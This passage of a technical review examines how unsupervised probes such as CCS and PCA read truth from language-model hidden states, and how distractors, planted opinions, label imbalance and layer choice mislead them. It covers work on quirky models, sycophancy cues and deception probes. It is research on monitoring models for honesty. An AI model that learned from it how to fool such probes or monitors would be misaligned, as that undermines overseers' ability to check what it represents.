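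One advantage of CCS and PCA is that they rarely switched to Bob's answers. Across all layers and models, an unsupervised probe's AUROC on Alice's easy questions predicted its AUROC on Bob's hard ones well. It did so much less well for supervised probes, because some late-layer probes scored well for Alice and badly for Bob. So a researcher with a few trusted labels on easy questions can judge an unsupervised probe more reliably than a supervised one, provided the probe was trained only on trustworthy prompts.

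Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses every layer instead of choosing one. It combines the probe outputs from all layers into a list of numbers and flags any list that is unusually far from those for Alice's easy questions. With CCS or PCA probes, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.9. Sign ambiguity doesn't matter here, because reversing a probe's output doesn't change the distance they used. But the detector can only show that the model may not be tracking the truth, not what the truth is.

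### Distractors in the training data

In the main quirky-model test, the misleading name never appeared in the probe's training data, whereas Farquhar and colleagues trained their probes on data that included the misleading feature. They worked mainly with layer 30 of Chinchilla, an 80-layer decoder-only model from DeepMind.

Their simplest distractor was a random word. They ended half of their film-review prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", independently of whether the review was positive. The PCA probe sorted the prompts by the word, and its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. CCS varied from run to run, but in many runs it also separated the two words perfectly.

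A more realistic version of the experiment randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to the prompt. The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a version of T5 finetuned to follow instructions, this effect was clear only after the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, but it never stated her opinion on the final question. Almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's answer on company texts, while the PCA probe stayed accurate.

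Farquhar and colleagues compared layers only in the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, and only on Chinchilla. Every layer they tried had the same problem. In the two-feature model, the distractor was stronger than truth at every depth, so no rule for choosing a layer could have made the probe find truth.

This is consistent with the quirky-model result. A middle layer helped there because the probe had learned from text without the misleading name. When Mallen and colleagues mixed both names into the training data, the unsupervised probes did much worse too.

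Alice's opinion can mislead a probe because the two texts in a contrast pair end in different answers, and only one matches hers. If the model represents that match, the difference between the texts reveals her opinion, even though taking the difference should cancel the sentence about Alice, which appears in both. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe might be detecting only whether two words in the prompt are the same. The experiment therefore shows that the probe missed the truth, but not that it found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs.

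### Cluster normalisation

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed removing such distractors before training the probe. They average the two hidden states of each contrast pair, cluster the averages, and then subtract the means within each cluster. Every pair contains one true and one false text, so truth should cancel in the averages, and the pairs should cluster by something else.

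Suppose each hidden state has three numbers. The first records the random word, the second records the combination of random word and answer, and the third records truth. Let $t$ be $1$ for a positive review and $-1$ for a negative one, each equally common with both words:

| Text | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| "positive", Banana | $(4, 3, t)$ | $(0, 0, t)$ |
| "negative", Banana | $(4, -3, -t)$ | $(0, 0, -t)$ |
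| "positive", Shed | $(-4, -3, t)$ | $(0, 0, t)$ |
| "negative", Shed | $(-4, 3, -t)$ | $(0, 0, -t)$ |

Ordinary normalisation subtracts the mean of all the "positive" texts, which is zero here, so it changes nothing. The within-pair differences are $(0, 6, 2t)$ for Banana and $(0, -6, 2t)$ for Shed, and a PCA probe picks the second coordinate. The pair averages are $(4, 0, 0)$ and $(-4, 0, 0)$, which form two obvious clusters. The mean of the "positive" texts in the Banana cluster is $(4, 3, 0)$, and subtracting it leaves only the truth coordinate, $t$.

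On layer 24 of Mistral-7B, the accuracies with distractors present were as follows:

| Probe | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS, ordinary normalisation | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS, cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PCA, ordinary normalisation | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| PCA, cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Supervised ceiling | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Laurito and colleagues also tested the random-word prompts at four depths (25%, 50%, 75% and the final layer) in six models. Cluster normalisation consistently did better than ordinary normalisation. This is better evidence than the single-layer result because it shows the benefit doesn't depend on a lucky choice of depth.

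They found weaker distractor effects than Farquhar and colleagues did. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS runs followed Alice's stated opinion, though most runs were near chance on sentiment. On three models, they couldn't reproduce the failure caused by Alice's dislike of capitalism.

The method also assumes that the right answers are balanced within each cluster, but clusters could be as small as five pairs. Even in a balanced dataset, five random pairs have a 1 in 16 chance of all sharing the same right answer. Subtracting the cluster's means would then remove the average truth signal along with the distractor.

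Cluster normalisation did not reduce the effect of instructions. With or without it, the PCA probe's accuracy on a set of true and false claims was 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.79 when the prompt added either a preamble about a careful Professor Smith or just the instructions given to him. A supervised probe scored 0.81 with all three prompts, so truth was equally readable under each, but the added text made it easier for an unsupervised probe to find.

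### Stress tests from 2026

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained a GSM8K problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to identify the correct one. For the sycophancy test, they added a remark that a professor had given one of the two solutions' answers, chosen at random.

Mentioning a professor's view lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and changing its tense changed them by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view is simply more salient to the model. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA on the sycophancy prompts, so its success with random words and Alice may not carry over to harder tasks.

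Asking for the right feature in the prompt didn't reliably help either. On a dataset of political statements, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but almost every method, including the probes meant to find truth, produced labels that agreed more with the statement's political leaning than with its correctness. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many PCA directions.

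All the probes in these tests used one fixed layer, chosen on GSM8K without the added cues. The results therefore can't show whether the professor's remark would have done less damage elsewhere in the network. Comparing the set-ups shows how little evidence there is on this point:

| Test | Layers compared | Did depth help? |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading prefix, Burns and colleagues | Encoder and decoder states of UnifiedQA | Yes, but the inputs differed too |
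| Quirky models, Mallen and colleagues | Every layer | Yes, for supervised probes trained on Alice |
| Alice's stated opinion, Farquhar and colleagues | Several layers of Chinchilla | No |
| Random words and implied opinion, Farquhar and colleagues | One per model | Unknown |
| Random words, Laurito and colleagues | Four depths in six models | Cluster normalisation helped more consistently |
| Professor's remark, Canavan and colleagues | One | Unknown |

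On Chinchilla, changing the layer did not protect unsupervised probes from an opinion in their own training data. The result is discouraging, but it covers only one model, from 2022. Laurito and colleagues also compared layers, using prompts that included an opinion attributed to someone named Alice. In models other than Mistral-7B, this opinion often interfered with probes that used ordinary normalisation.

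### Unbalanced answers

Unbalanced training data can also make a probe miss the truth, even without misleading text, because subtracting the group means then removes some of the truth signal. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, measured this effect on two of the datasets that Burns and colleagues had used. CCS became considerably worse once the split between the two answers reached 20/80 on film reviews and 10/90 on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The post didn't compare layers.

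The two-feature model suggests that imbalance should affect the choice of layer. Let $\pi$ be the share of questions whose right answer is "Yes". The variance along the truth coordinate is then $4\pi(1-\pi)a^2 + 1$, instead of $a^2 + 1$ for balanced data. If the distractor itself stays balanced, PCA finds truth only when

$$a > \frac{b}{2\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

With the earlier distractor strength of $b = 1.5$, the PCA probe works only where truth has a strength above 1.5 on balanced data, 1.88 at an 80/20 split and 2.5 at 90/10. Truth had strengths of 1.0, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.0 at the four successive layers in that example, so the probe works at the third and fourth layers on balanced data, only at the fourth at 80/20, and at none of them at 90/10. A layer that works on a balanced benchmark could therefore fail on real data with an unknown balance.

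Real training sets aren't always so predictable. Canavan and colleagues found that training only on correct GSM8K solutions hurt CCS and PCA, while training only on incorrect ones didn't. This may be because wrong solutions vary more in how obviously wrong they are, so subtracting the mean would still leave some variation along the truth direction for a probe to find.

They also tested a task where imbalance is likely in practice, telling malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only one method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. This was a probe trained with labels on simple number comparisons instead of the unbalanced data, and it reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. On the 8B model it reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with balanced training data.

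Balancing the data properly would require the missing labels. Canavan and colleagues suggest resampling the training set using rough labels from a weak classifier, such as the model's own zero-shot answers. They warn that salient distractors could spoil this too, because the model's answers may follow the same cues that mislead the probe.

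## How do published papers choose the layer, and which of their rules use labels?

Most published rules for choosing a layer use labels at some point. Some papers fix the layer in advance, but many compare layers on labelled examples from the task of interest, which is impossible when that task has no labels. Others use labels from a different task and assume the same layer will work for the new task.

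### Fixing the layer in advance

The simplest rule is to read the last layer, as Burns and colleagues did in their main results. Maiya and colleagues did the same when they compared probe directions across datasets. The rule requires no labels, although in an encoder-decoder model researchers must still choose between the encoder's last layer and the decoder's. But a probe so close to the output is more likely to follow the model's answer.

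In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues described the same family of probes as reading an intermediate layer. Wang and colleagues report that papers on hallucination detection also commonly use a fixed intermediate layer, often the middle one. They give the example of Chen and colleagues (2024), whose EigenScore method measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers to a question differ.

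Probing a fixed middle layer requires no labels from the new task, but the evidence for this rule comes from labelled sweeps of other models and tasks. The rule therefore assumes that the best relative depth is similar across models and tasks. Aiersilan's sweeps are a counterexample, because the band where supervised probes peaked in Qwen2.5-7B began five layers after the midpoint.

### Comparing layers with labels

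Some papers test a small grid of layers. According to Wang and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tried layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and the last in a 32-layer model, while Orgad and colleagues (2025) tried every fifth layer from 1 to 31. Both found that intermediate layers did best. A grid saves computation, but the researcher still needs labels to score each layer. A grid can also miss the best region. Azaria and Mitchell's starts at layer 16, so it excludes layer 13, where Aiersilan's TruthfulQA probe for Llama-3.1-8B peaked.

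Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where CCS did best on unmodified GSM8K. They used the same layer for their other probes, including the PCA probe and the supervised ceiling. This may favour CCS slightly, because another probe could do best at a different layer.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, acknowledge a similar bias. They trained supervised probes to detect deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose each layer with a difference-in-means probe, then tested logistic regression at the same layer.

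The procedure chooses the layer by five-fold cross-validation on the training data, without using the evaluation sets. Both members of a pair stay in the same fold, so the probe is never scored on a text after training on the other member of its pair. The rule takes the earliest layer with the highest AUROC.

Some criteria look automatic but also depend on labels. Wang and colleagues tested three that use the loss of a supervised probe:

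- the validation loss, which measures the probe's error on held-out examples after a single training run;
- the relative gradient norm, which divides the size of the loss gradient by the size of the probe's weights;
- the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how consistent the gradients are.

All three require the correct answers, because the loss compares the probe's output with them. None of the three reliably found good layers.

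You can also rank layers using only labels from other tasks. In *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) choose the layer with the highest average AUROC across several labelled tasks, leaving out the task they want to solve.

### Polarity-aware CCS

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to harmful and safe statements in 16 models. They trained a probe at every layer and reported results by depth rather than choosing one layer. Each item contains two opposing statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", so each item has four texts.

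Sadiekh and colleagues use labels to select models for part of their analysis. They include only models whose probes reached an accuracy of 0.625 or higher in at least one group of layers, and calculating that accuracy requires knowing which statement is harmful.

They also report that in models with at least 2 billion parameters, CCS accuracy exceeded 0.625 at 52.4% of layers and reached 0.75 at 28%. In smaller models, the figures were 19% and 1.6%. The task was recognising harm rather than truth, but the figures suggest that an unsupervised probe can be much more sensitive to the choice of layer than Aiersilan's supervised probes were.

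One of their two new metrics could in principle rank layers without labels. For opposing statements $x$ and $\bar x$, the contradiction index is

$$CI = p(x^+)\,p(\bar x^+) + p(x^-)\,p(\bar x^-)$$

where the plus and minus signs stand for "Yes" and "No". Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to $x^+$ and $\bar x^-$, and 0.1 to $x^-$ and $\bar x^+$. The index is then $0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$. If the probe instead agrees with both statements, giving 0.9 to each "Yes" and 0.1 to each "No", the index is 0.82.

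Swapping the two statements in a pair doesn't change the index, so a researcher can calculate it without knowing which one is harmful. But a low index doesn't show that the probe detects harm. On pairs that differ only by the word "not", a probe that detects only this word could also get a low index. In the dataset that Sadiekh and colleagues built from such pairs, 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones contain "not", so that probe would be only about 53% accurate at identifying harmful statements.

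### The rules compared

| Rule | Example | Labels required |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | Burns and colleagues; Maiya and colleagues | None |
| Fixed middle layer | Chen and colleagues | None from the task, but earlier labelled sweeps motivate the rule |
| Best layer in a small grid | Azaria and Mitchell; Orgad and colleagues | From the same task |
| Best layer in a sweep | Canavan and colleagues; Bajwa and Poesio | From the same task or a closely related one |
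| Earliest informative layer | Mallen and colleagues | From trusted examples of the same task |
| Best average layer on other tasks | Li and colleagues | From other tasks only |
| Every layer, with an accuracy filter | Sadiekh and colleagues | From the same task, for the filter |

Of these rules, only the first two and the one from Li and colleagues can choose a layer for a task with no labels of its own. Mallen and colleagues' rule could also do so, but only if someone had correct answers for easier or more trustworthy examples.

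### The earliest informative layer

Mallen and colleagues first measure each layer's AUROC on held-out examples from the same distribution as the probe's training data. Call this $A_{\text{ID}}(\ell)$, and call its highest value over all $L$ layers $A_{\text{max}}$. The informative layers are those in the set

$$\mathcal{I} = \{\ell : A_{\text{ID}}(\ell) - 0.5 \ge 0.95\,(A_{\text{max}} - 0.5)\}$$

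The rule selects the earliest layer in this set. If the set is empty, it selects the middle layer, $\lfloor L/2 \rfloor$.

The threshold applies to the improvement over chance, not to the AUROC itself. If the best AUROC is 0.90, a layer needs at least $0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.88$ to qualify. Here is an invented sweep:

| Layer | 6 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on Alice's questions | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

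The earliest-informative-layer rule gives layer 12, whereas choosing the highest AUROC would give layer 28. The rule is based on the depth pattern that Mallen and colleagues found in their quirky models. Its threshold excludes the early layers, which provide little signal, and taking the earliest remaining layer avoids the late ones, where a probe may copy the model's output. This makes the probe slightly less accurate on trusted text.

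In the main test, the rule used the correct answers to Alice's easy questions and none of the answers to Bob's hard ones. That is realistic if humans can check the easy questions. But Mallen and colleagues also trained CCS on Alice's and Bob's prompts together, and in that case the same rule would require true labels for both.

The rule's design also depended on some labels from Bob's prompts. Mallen and colleagues introduced it after seeing how probes generalised to Bob at each depth, although they cite earlier papers with similar findings. This is a much weaker use of labels than choosing a layer separately for each of the 96 models, but the rule could still work better on this benchmark than on a new one.

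The middle-layer fallback offers little protection when a probe fails at every depth. The best layer always satisfies the condition if its AUROC is at least 0.5, so the fallback applies only when every layer scores below chance. If the best AUROC is 0.54 by luck, the rule selects the first layer with at least 0.538 instead of the middle one.

Choosing an early layer can be risky for a PCA probe. In the two-feature model with a distractor of strength 1.5, the probe first works at the layer where truth has strength 1.6. Its AUROC is 0.988 there and 0.998 at the next layer, where truth has strength 2.0. The rule selects the earlier layer because its AUROC exceeds the threshold of about 0.973. If a researcher then refits the probe on harder questions where the distractor has strength 1.7, the probe at the selected layer falls to chance, while the probe one layer later still works.

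This risk arises only when the researcher refits the probe. A direction fitted on easy questions stays the same when the researcher applies it to hard ones, so the distractor can't replace truth as the direction of greatest variance.

### How choosing by test accuracy inflates results

Labels cause a separate problem when the same questions both select the layer and measure its accuracy. Suppose 32 probes guess at random on 400 questions. Each probe's accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of

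$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} = 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer will score about 55%. If the researcher also gives each probe whichever sign makes it more accurate, the relevant quantity is the largest distance from 50% in either direction. That averages 2.35 standard deviations, for a best score of about 56%.

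The inflation depends on the size of the test set:

| Test questions | One layer, sign chosen | Best of 32 layers, sign fixed | Best of 32 layers, sign chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 62% |
| 400 | 52% | 55% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 53% | 54% |

A grid reduces the problem because it includes fewer candidate layers. With 400 questions, the best of five layers that perform at chance scores about 53%, or 54% if the researcher also chooses the sign.

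Real layers aren't independent. If the random errors in the accuracies of any two layers have correlation $\rho$, the inflation from choosing a layer is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.75$ it halves, so the best of 32 layers would score about 52.6% with the sign fixed. This is only a rough estimate, because correlations are probably higher between neighbouring layers than between distant ones.

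The same effect can make a good rule look bad. Suppose all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent. On 400 questions, the best layer will score about 84% by chance, so a rule that always picks layer 16 will seem to have a selection gap of 4 points even though no layer is better. To avoid this, a researcher can find the oracle layer on half of the questions and compare it with the rule's layer on the other half.

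A rule that uses labels to choose the layer still needs those labels when the results are reported on separate data. Bajwa and Poesio report their main results on separate evaluation sets, so choosing the layer doesn't directly inflate those results. But someone with no labels for deception couldn't have followed their procedure.

Random probes also show why 50% can be too low a baseline. Mallen and colleagues cite Roger (2023), who found that some probes with random weights reached a high AUROC once labels were used to choose their sign. Mallen and colleagues also sampled random probes, chose each probe's sign using Alice's easy questions, and tested the probes on Bob's hard ones. They found that reasonably discriminative directions were fairly common. Many directions in a hidden state correlate somewhat with the truth, so this result isn't sampling noise. A paper that reports CCS at its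 best layer should therefore compare it with random probes at their best layer.

### When a borrowed layer will work

If a task has no labels, borrowing a layer from a labelled task is an obvious fallback. Li and colleagues have the most explicit procedure. They fit a difference-in-means direction at every layer on 70% of each source task's questions and calculate its AUROC on the other 30%. With $S$ source tasks, the chosen layer is

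$$\hat\ell = \arg\max_{\ell}\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \text{AUROC}_s(\ell)$$

They apply this to six question-answering datasets and seven areas of mathematics, each time treating one as the new task and the rest as sources. Their full method then uses as few as 25 labelled questions from the new task to weight the source detectors, but those labels don't affect the choice of layer.

For a borrowed layer to work, the two accuracy curves don't have to be equally high. It's enough for them to have roughly the same shape. Let $A_S(\ell)$ be the probe's accuracy on the source task and $A_T(\ell)$ its accuracy on the target task, and suppose that for some constant $c$ and every layer

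$$|A_T(\ell) - A_S(\ell) - c| \le \delta$$

Choosing the best source layer then gives a selection gap of at most $2\delta$ on the target. To see why, let $\ell_S$ and $\ell_T$ be the best layers for the two tasks:

$$A_T(\ell_T) \le A_S(\ell_T) + c + \delta \le A_S(\ell_S) + c + \delta \le A_T(\ell_S) + 2\delta$$

The middle step holds because no layer beats $\ell_S$ on the source task. The constant $c$ cancels, so the target task can be much harder overall without changing the bound. For example, if the target's curve is 15 points lower with deviations of at most 2 points, the gap is at most 4 points.

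A PCA probe can easily break this condition. If its accuracy jumps from 50% to 95% at layer 10 on the source task but at layer 14 on the target, then at layers 10–13 it is 95% accurate on the source and 50% accurate on the target. The smallest possible $\delta$ is then 22.5 points, which allows a gap of 45. A researcher who borrows layer 10, the earliest good layer on the source, loses the full 45 points, while one who borrows a layer from the middle of the source's plateau may lose nothing.

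### Does the best layer carry over in practice?

The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from supervised probes. As with the hallucination datasets of Wang and colleagues, the best layer differed between Bajwa and Poesio's three behaviours, within a single 32-layer model:

| Behaviour | Selected layer | Relative depth | AUROC in cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 37.5% | 1.000 |
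| Sycophancy | 19 | 59.4% | 0.940 |
| High stakes | 20 | 62.5% | 0.949 |

A difference in the best layer matters only if accuracy falls between the two layers, and the AUROC for deception stayed at 0.996 or higher from layer 11 to layer 20. Using the layer selected for sycophancy or high stakes would therefore have lowered the deception probe's AUROC by at most 0.004 on this data. For hallucination probes, Aiersilan estimated a loss of at most 0.02 from using one fixed layer per model.

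Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex behaviours are easiest to detect in later layers. Their deception examples differ only in whether the instruction is to be honest or deceptive. Detecting sycophancy requires comparing a reply with the truth of the user's claim, and detecting high stakes requires understanding a whole situation. Three behaviours are too few to establish a trend, and the texts also differ in length, with a median of six probed tokens for deception and 58 for high stakes. But if the pattern is real, a layer chosen on an easy task will tend to be too shallow for a hard one, which is riskier for a PCA probe than a layer that is too deep.

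Relative depth may not carry over between models either. Bajwa and Poesio compare their high-stakes result, layer 20 of 32, with that of McKenzie and colleagues (2025), who used the same training data and selected layer 31 of 80 in a 70-billion-parameter model. These layers are at depths of 62.5% and 38.75%. Using the smaller model's relative depth in the 80-layer model would have given layer 50. McKenzie and colleagues used a different probe and selected by accuracy instead of AUROC, so model size may not explain the whole difference.

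The best evidence for unsupervised probes is the correlation Mallen and colleagues found between AUROC on Alice's easy questions and AUROC on Bob's hard ones. But the correlation pools probes from all layers and models, so part of it may arise because some models are easier to probe than others. The easy and hard questions also came from the same dataset. Canavan and colleagues made a larger change, from arithmetic to political claims, when they reused their GSM8K layer.

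If a researcher uses labels from another task, it makes sense to rank the layers with the same unsupervised probe that will run on the target task, because the layer where a supervised probe scores best could be too early for PCA. Canavan and colleagues could have ranked the layers by CCS accuracy on their labelled set of simple number comparisons, which would have been consistent with their definition of the problem.

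The borrowed examples can also determine the probe's sign. After training a probe on the unlabelled target task, the researcher can run it on the labelled easy questions and reverse it if its AUROC is below 0.5. This works only if the probe's direction has the same meaning in both tasks. An AUROC close to 0.5 on the easy questions would suggest that it doesn't, or that the probe has found something other than truth.

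## Can the probe's own loss pick the layer?

CCS can already choose between probes without labels, because Burns and colleagues run it with ten random restarts and keep the probe with the lowest unsupervised loss. For encoder-decoder models, they also use the loss to choose between the encoder's last layer and the decoder's. They take whichever generally gives the lower loss, which was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0.

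The obvious extension is to train CCS at every layer and keep the layer with the lowest loss:

$$\hat\ell = \arg\min_{\ell}\; \min_{r}\; L_{\text{CCS}}(\ell, r)$$

where $r$ runs over the random restarts. For a 32-layer model and ten restarts this means 320 probes, which is affordable because each one is a linear classifier on stored vectors.

The precedent slightly supports using the loss to pick the layer. On UnifiedQA, the loss was lower for the encoder states, which did about as well as the decoder states on ordinary prompts and 10 points better with the misleading prefix. However, this is one choice between two positions, and the two probes received different inputs. For T0, the loss was lower for the decoder's last layer, which is probably the riskier position.

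### What a low loss means

The two texts in a pair have positions $c + s$ and $c - s$ along a given direction in the hidden states, where $c$ is what they have in common and $s$ is half the difference between them. If $s$ is larger than $c$ in absolute value, the texts fall on opposite sides of zero. Multiplying the probe's weights by a large number then pushes one probability to 1 and the other to 0, and the loss for that pair goes to zero. If $c$ is larger, both texts fall on the same side, so the same scaling pushes both probabilities to the same extreme and the consistency loss goes to 1.

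With the symmetric confidence term of Farquhar and colleagues, the loss of a probe with very large weights is the share of pairs whose members fall on the same side of the probe's decision boundary. A low loss on new pairs is evidence that some feature at that layer reverses between the two answers and outweighs what the texts share. A very early layer may have no such feature, because the model has barely connected the question with the answer. The loss should therefore help rule out layers that lack one, but it is much less clear whether it can do more.

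### Layers with different scales

Hidden states often get longer with depth, because each layer of a standard transformer adds its output to a running total. The extra length affects the probe's loss even when it doesn't affect accuracy.

Suppose the two members of every pair lie at $1$ and $-1$ along the truth direction in one layer and at $0.1$ and $-0.1$ in another, with everything else scaled down in proportion. Both layers separate the pairs perfectly. If training ends with a weight of 5 along that direction in both, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.007 in the first layer but 0.62 and 0.38 in the second. The losses are about 0.00004 and 0.14. Choosing the layer by its loss would strongly favor the first, even though the two differ only in scale.

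Training for longer would narrow the difference, but Burns and colleagues fix training at 1,000 passes over the data and the learning rate at 0.01. Their optimiser also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, which hinders the probe on the layer that needs larger weights.

Normalisation fixes most of this. Burns et al. subtract the group means from the hidden states and also rescale them by their average length. They call the rescaling inessential for CCS, which is reasonable at a single layer but not when comparing losses between layers. Laurito et al. and Farquhar et al. divide by the standard deviation instead. Farquhar et al. do this separately for each coordinate, so that a few coordinates with huge values don't set the scale for all the others.

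None of these methods equalises the share of variation due to truth across layers. If truth accounts for 10% of a typical vector's length at one layer and 1% at another, the probe at the second layer still needs much larger weights to become equally confident.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* argues that consistency should be relative, so that what the two texts share is small compared with how far they spread along the probe's direction. A simple version of such a measure is

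$$R(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i \left[\theta^\top\left(\tilde\phi(x_i^+) + \tilde\phi(x_i^-)\right)\right]^2}{\sum_i \left[\theta^\top\tilde\phi(x_i^+)\right]^2 + \sum_i \left[\theta^\top\tilde\phi(x_i^-)\right]^2}$$

It is 0 when the members of each pair are mirror images along $\theta$, 1 when their positions are uncorrelated, and 2 when their positions coincide. Multiplying every vector at a layer by the same number doesn't change it, so it's easier to compare across layers than the CCS loss.

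The paper turns relative consistency into an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and needs no random starting weights. The two versions of this method matched CCS closely on most datasets and also worked in some cases where the PCA probe failed. When the probes were applied at the full stop after the answer, PCA scored 56%, 51% and 53% on datasets of number comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews, while both versions scored between 93% and 99%. These results all come from one layer, so it remains unknown whether the eigenvalues could rank layers.

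### A probe can fit almost any labelling

A more serious problem arises when the hidden state's width $d$, its number of coordinates, is much larger than the number of training pairs $n$. Subtracting the group means makes the vectors in each group sum to zero, so at most $2n - 2$ of the $2n$ vectors are linearly independent.

Suppose that $d \ge 2n - 2$ and that the vectors have no other linear dependencies. Then for any numbers $u_1, \dots, u_n$ that sum to zero, some choice of weights $\theta$ satisfies

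$$\theta^\top\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = u_i, \qquad \theta^\top\tilde\phi(x_i^-) = -u_i$$

for every pair. Now label the questions "Yes" and "No" in any way at all, with $k$ of them labelled "Yes" and $k$ neither $0$ nor $n$. Set $u_i = M/k$ for the "Yes" questions and $u_i = -M/(n-k)$ for the rest. These numbers sum to zero, as required. As $M$ grows, $p(x_i^+)$ goes to 1 and $p(x_i^-)$ to 0 for the "Yes" questions, and the reverse happens for the others. The loss goes to zero.

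A linear probe can reach near-zero training loss on every labelling except "all Yes" and "all No". With ten pairs, that is 1,022 of the 1,024 possible labellings, and only a few of those are close to the true one.

This situation is common. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, so the condition holds for up to 2,049 pairs. Burns and colleagues train on 600 questions from most datasets and usually combine about nine prompts, which gives about 5,400 pairs. But different wordings of one question produce similar vectors, so these pairs constrain the probe less than 5,400 unrelated pairs would. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a probe can overfit with somewhat more pairs than it allows.

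When every layer can reach near-zero training loss, ranking the layers by that loss mostly shows where the optimiser worked fastest. Computing the loss on held-out pairs solves this problem. It requires no labels, because the CCS loss, unlike a supervised probe's validation loss, doesn't use any. All the wordings of one question should go on the same side of the split, since otherwise the probe could score well on held-out pairs that are nearly identical to its training pairs.

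Memorising training pairs doesn't help a probe on held-out pairs. If the two members of a new pair fall independently along the probe's direction, they land on the same side about half the time, so a probe with large weights has a loss of about 0.5.

### An accurate probe with a high held-out loss

Held-out loss can also mislead, because a probe with high loss may still be accurate. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) measured this loss for CCS probes on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets where a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. The loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every input, yet CCS still had high test accuracy.

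Roger found that the probes were overconfident. They often called both "Yes" and "No" true, or both false, but tended to give the right one a higher probability. For example, a probe might assign 0.99 to the correct answer and 0.90 to the wrong one. The consistency loss is $0.89^2 = 0.79$, the confidence loss is $0.90^2 = 0.81$, and the total is 1.60. The averaged prediction is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.99 + 0.10) = 0.545$, which is still correct. If a fifth of the held-out pairs look like this and the others have no loss, the average loss is 0.32 and the accuracy is 100%.

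This makes it hard to use 0.2 as a cutoff for rejecting bad layers. It also means a difference in held-out loss between two layers could reflect different amounts of overconfidence rather than different accuracy. Roger recommends more data or stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Removing the regularisation made the held-out loss much worse but lowered accuracy only somewhat.

In a reply to the post, a member of the original CCS team said that the distinction between training and test data isn't essential for an unsupervised method, because the aim is to get correct answers to the hard questions and researchers can train on those questions directly. That's a fair point about how to use CCS, but it doesn't help with choosing a layer, because a training loss near zero at every layer can't rank the layers, whichever questions the probe was trained on.

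A possible fix is to multiply each probe's weights by a constant chosen to minimise the loss on one held-out set, and then compare the layers' losses on another. This would remove much of the overconfidence without changing the probe's direction. Nobody seems to have tested it for choosing a layer.

### Farquhar's theorems

A low loss does not show that the probe tracks truth, even with plenty of pairs, good normalisation and a reliable held-out loss. This follows from two results that Farquhar and colleagues proved.

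The first is that any yes-or-no property of the questions can bring the loss to zero, and the proof is short. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property and 0 otherwise. Define a probe by $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Then

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

The second equation holds because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero. The probe's averaged prediction is $\tfrac{1}{2}[h + (1-(1-h))] = h$, so it answers "Yes" exactly when the question has the property. The property could be having an even number of letters.

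The second theorem starts from any existing probe, including an imperfect one, and any set of answers that someone would like it to give. On the questions where the probe already gives the desired answer, leave it alone. On the others, replace $p(x^+)$ with $1 - p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$ with $1 - p(x^-)$. The consistency loss stays the same, because

$$\left[(1-p(x^+)) + (1-p(x^-)) - 1\right]^2 = \left[p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\right]^2$$

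The symmetric confidence loss takes the minimum of the two probabilities and their complements, and the replacement only reorders those four numbers. The averaged prediction changes from $\tilde p$ to $1 - \tilde p$, which reverses the answer. The new probe therefore has exactly the same loss as the old one and gives whatever answers we choose.

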